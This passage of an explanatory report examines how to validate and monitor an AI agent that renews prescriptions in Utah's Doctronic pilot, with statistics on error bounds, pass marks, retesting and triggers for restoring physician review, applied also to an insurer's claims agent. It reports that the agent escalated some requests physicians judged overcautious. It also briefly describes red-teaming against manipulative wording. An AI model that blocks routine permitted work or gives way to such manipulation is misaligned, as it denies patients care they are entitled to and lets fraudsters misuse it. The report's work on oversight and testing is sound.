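The percentages also allow a rough estimate of how well the agent escalates. For 1,000 requests, the first physicians' verdicts work out as follows:

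| | Agent recommended renewal | Agent escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Physician found renewal appropriate, or escalation overcautious | 655 | 87 |
| Physician wanted more information, or agreed with the escalation | 65 | 193 |

By this count, 258 requests needed a physician's attention and the agent escalated 193 of them, or 75%. It also escalated about 12% of the requests that didn't need attention. The 75% rises to about 90% if only the cases that both physicians questioned count as misses.

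A request for more information doesn't prove the renewal was wrong. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate. But physicians were approving every renewal, so the absence of incidents reflects their work as well as the agent's.

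The results are less impressive than the figures from before the launch. In January, a state spokesperson told Axios that the agent's recommendations had matched physicians' in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The figure probably comes from a company study, cited in the agreement, of 500 urgent-care consultations in which treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while the agent would renew prescriptions for long-term treatment, so the study was weak evidence of how well it would do that work.

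### What a clean record can prove

Suppose experts check *n* decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* for which this probability is 5%. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives these limits:

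| Decisions checked, with no errors | The true error rate could still be | Errors per 100,000 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Even a few errors raise the limit considerably. With one error, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with five it becomes 10.5. One error in 250 decisions is therefore compatible with a true error rate as high as 1.9%.

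The rule assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the agent will handle later, that errors occur independently, and that the experts recognise every error. If they recognise only a share *c* of errors, the limit is 3/(cn). If the experts catch half of all errors, for example, 250 clean cases give an error rate limit of 2.4%, and a limit of 0.1% requires 6,000 clean cases.

Requiring a perfect record can also reject good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 cases without an error. If the insurer instead checks about 19,400 cases and allows up to 12 errors, a pass still establishes that the error rate is below 0.1%, and this agent has about an 80% chance of passing.

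### Pass marks in the newer pilots

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including physicians' agreement and the share of requests the agent approves, but sets no pass marks. The state therefore has to decide whether the results are good enough after seeing them, which makes it easier to accept a disappointing figure. Utah's later pilots are stricter:

| | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
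|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions of acne creams and similar treatments |
| Approval before release | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Later review | Monthly random sample | Regular sample |
| Pass mark | More than 98% agreement, then more than 99% | At least 95% agreement and no missed exclusion |

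The Legion figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of the two renewal pilots. Doctronic's agent would have failed Legion's first test whether its agreement rate was 91% or 97%, but the two pilots cover different drugs and may count disagreements differently.

Legion's pass marks leave considerable uncertainty about an agent's true disagreement rate. The first stage requires more than 98% agreement in 250 cases, which allows at most four disagreements. An agent with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing. In the second stage, an agent could pass with nine disagreements in 1,000 cases, a result compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%.

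Nolla's agent started in the autumn, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It can only choose from treatments that people have approved in advance, and it can't treat severe acne or prescribe tablets. If physicians agreed with exactly 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could be about 10%, because the sample is small. The agent's limits partly compensate for this uncertainty, since a poorly chosen acne cream usually does less harm than a wrongly renewed heart drug.

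### Rare harms and small groups

Suppose that one renewal in 10,000 puts a patient in hospital. The first 250 cases have a 2.5% chance of including one, and the first 1,250 have a 12% chance. To show that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, physicians would need to review about 30,000 cases without finding one. That would take 2,250 hours at 4.5 minutes per case. But at that rate of harm, a service that renews a million prescriptions a year would cause about 100 hospital stays annually.

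An organisation can often make a rare harm less likely or less severe more easily than it can measure its frequency. Utah's removal of flecainide is one example. In its May memorandum, the state also proposed that the agent ask about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and escalate if the patient reports any sign of it. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. An insurer could require a person to approve any refusal of surgery instead of trying to prove that such refusals are almost never wrong.

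Small groups cause a similar problem. If 5% of patients are over 80, a sample of 250 includes only about 12 of them. Even with no errors among those 12, the true error rate for the group could be as high as 22%. (The 3/n formula gives 25% because it is less accurate for small samples.) Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 patients over 80, and a random sample would need about 6,000 patients to include that many. The organisation can review fewer cases overall by selecting more patients from this group and reporting their results separately.

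Utah's change to 250 prescriptions per group of medicines goes in this direction, but each group may still contain dozens of drugs. Showing that the error rate is no higher than 1% for each of 190 drugs would take 57,000 cases without an error. Testing many groups also gives a poor agent more chances to pass in at least one. If the error rate is 1% in each of nine groups, each group has an 8% chance of showing no errors over 250 cases, and the chance that at least one group does so is 53%.

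The number of cases in which the agent could make the mistake in question matters most. By the first physicians' count, about 65 of every 250 requests in Utah needed a physician's attention. Even if the agent had escalated all 65, its long-run miss rate for such cases could still be about 4.6%. An insurer worried about wrongful refusals should likewise count only the claims in which a refusal was a real possibility, leaving out the simple bills that any agent would pay.

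### A trial with its pass marks set in advance

IDx-DR, the eye-disease software that the FDA authorised in 2018, is not a language model, and its task was much narrower than renewing 190 drugs. But its trial avoided several weaknesses of the Utah data:

| | IDx-DR | Doctronic, phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass marks | Set before the trial | None in the agreement |
| Right answer | Independent experts graded more detailed images of the same eyes | The company's physicians reviewed the agent's recommendations |
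| Software during the test | Fixed | Open to change |
| Use without a clinician's approval | After the trial and FDA authorisation | After the state approves phase 2 |

Of the 900 patients in the IDx-DR trial, 819 had analysable results, and 198 of those had the disease. The software detected it in 173 of them, or 87%. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 82% to 92%, so the true rate could have been slightly below the 85% minimum. A trial of 900 people can therefore leave the detection rate uncertain, because only a minority of them have the disease.

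The FDA authorised the software even though it missed about one patient in eight. That miss rate can be acceptable for a screening test because many people with diabetes would otherwise skip the examination, and those who are screened can be tested again. A similar miss rate would not be acceptable for dangerous drug interactions. The trial is therefore a better model for how to collect evidence than for how many errors to allow.

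Utah's approach also has advantages. The agent handles real users' requests, including those with blurred photographs and vague answers, and the state can add safeguards as problems appear. An organisation can combine the two methods by setting its pass marks and having outsiders judge the cases before releasing the agent in stages.

### How many errors do people make?

An agent that gets 1% of cases wrong may be an improvement if people get 3% wrong. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging, since no agent can agree with two physicians who disagree. But it doesn't show that the agent is as safe as a physician, because some disagreements involve more dangerous errors than others. An agent that overlooks drug interactions and a physician who orders too many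 blood tests might each disagree with a second physician 9% of the time.

The comparison also depends on what would happen without the agent. In its May memorandum, the state argued that ordinary renewals often get little attention. In many clinics, a physician covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests without studying each patient's recent results. Utah pharmacists can already supply a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But the state acknowledged that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while the agent can do neither. Missing records matter most in the long-term conditions that the agent handles.

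For some patients, the alternative is no renewal at all. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Stopping a blood pressure drug has risks, so an agent slightly less accurate than a physician could still help these patients. The same agent could be worse for patients who would otherwise have seen their own doctor. About three months into the pilot, the state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits for either group.

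An insurer can measure the human error rate directly. It could have its handlers and the agent decide the same claims separately, then ask experienced assessors to judge both sets of decisions without knowing which came from the agent. If it used separate claims for each, it would need about

2p(1 − p) × 6.2 / d²

claims per side to show, with an 80% chance of success, that the agent's error rate is at most *d* higher than the handlers'. Here *p* is the error rate the insurer expects on both sides. With an error rate of 2% and a permitted difference of one percentage point, that is about 2,400 claims for the agent and 2,400 for the handlers. Using the same claims for both usually requires fewer, because it removes differences in difficulty.

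### Unusual cases and deliberate manipulation

A random sample contains mostly ordinary cases, so an organisation also needs difficult ones written by experts, such as a patient who became pregnant after the last prescription or whose hospital stopped the drug last week. For the knee claim, these would be fifty versions of a file with an ambiguous remark about earlier pain. The insurer should report the results for difficult files separately. If they make up half the test but only 2% of real claims, the combined error rate measures neither how often the model fails on difficult files nor how often it would fail on real claims.

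The rule of three doesn't apply to deliberate manipulation, because an attacker doesn't choose cases at random. Suppose one wording in a million causes an agent to approve a false claim. A sample of 3,000 ordinary claims almost certainly won't include that wording, but a fraudster who finds it can use it every day.

The usual test is *red-teaming*, in which specialists try to make the system fail. In Utah, an outside team found potential weaknesses in Doctronic's agent under hostile use. The state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that separate blocks prevented the agent from supplying controlled substances. Distinguishing typical from hostile users is reasonable here because someone who lies to get a blood pressure tablet mostly endangers themselves. An insurer can't rely on that distinction, because people have a financial reason to deceive a claims agent.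 An insurer needs payment limits that hold even when the agent is fooled, and new red-teaming whenever the agent gains a tool or starts reading a new kind of document.

### When the model changes

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had judged many escalations overcautious. The 91% agreement rate would not automatically apply to the tuned agent, because the extra renewals would come from cases that the earlier version would have escalated as doubtful. Michelle Mello of Stanford, cited by TechTarget, fears that companies may significantly change a product after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

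An organisation can reduce the work of retesting by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases. Suppose an insurer's two versions decide 60 of 3,000 claims differently. Assessors need to judge only those 60, without knowing which version gave which answer. If the new version is right in 45 and wrong in 15, the overall error rate has fallen by one percentage point. The insurer should still read the 15 new errors. If most of them are refusals of surgery, it may reasonably keep the old version.

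Stored cases lose their value if developers repeatedly adjust the agent to pass them. The insurer should therefore hide some of them from the developers and regularly add recent claims. It also has to repeat the red-teaming and reset any confidence thresholds.

Both sides can agree on the tests before any change takes place. The FDA's procedure for updates to medical devices, called a *predetermined change control plan*, also covers the pass marks and the risks. An insurer's plan for its claims agent might include these entries:

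| Change | Test before release | Human approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New physiotherapy cap | Stored claims with physiotherapy, checked against the new policy | First 50 claims with physiotherapy |
| New version of the model | 3,000 stored claims, difficult cases and red-teaming | First 250 claims, then review of the next 1,000 |
| New kind of insurance, such as travel | A complete new trial | Every claim until the trial is complete |

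The plan works only if the insurer knows about the change, so its contract with the supplier should require advance notice of every update and let the insurer keep using the old version until the tests are finished.

### When to bring the human check back

Monitoring can find faults that were too rare to appear in the trial, but this may take months if physicians review only a small sample. Suppose that Doctronic's agent reaches phase 3 and renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, of which physicians review 5%. A fault that affects 1% of renewals has only a 39% chance of appearing in the first month's sample, even if physicians recognise it every time. That chance reaches 95% after six months, when about 60 patients have already received a faulty renewal. Reviewing 10% would halve both the delay and the number of patients affected.

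Other signals can reveal problems sooner than the sample does. Doctronic must report complaints and known harm to the state every month, and from phase 2 it must also track how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. A sudden rise in these requests could indicate a problem. A fall in the agent's own escalations also deserves attention, because it may mean that the agent has become more accurate or that it no longer detects doubtful cases.

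Monitoring protects patients only if somebody acts on the results. Either side can end the Doctronic agreement at any time, but the agreement doesn't list any event that automatically restores physicians' approval. The newer pilots in which an agent diagnoses and treats patients do have such triggers. According to the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The report immediately suspends the agent's autonomy, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

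A gradual decline needs a numerical trigger. Suppose an insurer expects an error rate of 1% and has experts review 300 random claims a month. They would normally find about three errors, so the insurer could decide in advance to restore human approval if they find eight or more. If the error rate hadn't changed, this would happen by chance in about 1.2% of months, or once in seven years. If the error rate rose to 3%, there would be a 68% chance of reaching the trigger in the first month and a 90% chance within two months. A lower trigger would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

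The manager whose budget depends on the savings should not make the decision. The insurer could give its risk department the power to suspend the agent and require a new trial before it resumes. The insurer must also keep enough trained staff to take over on the first morning of a suspension.
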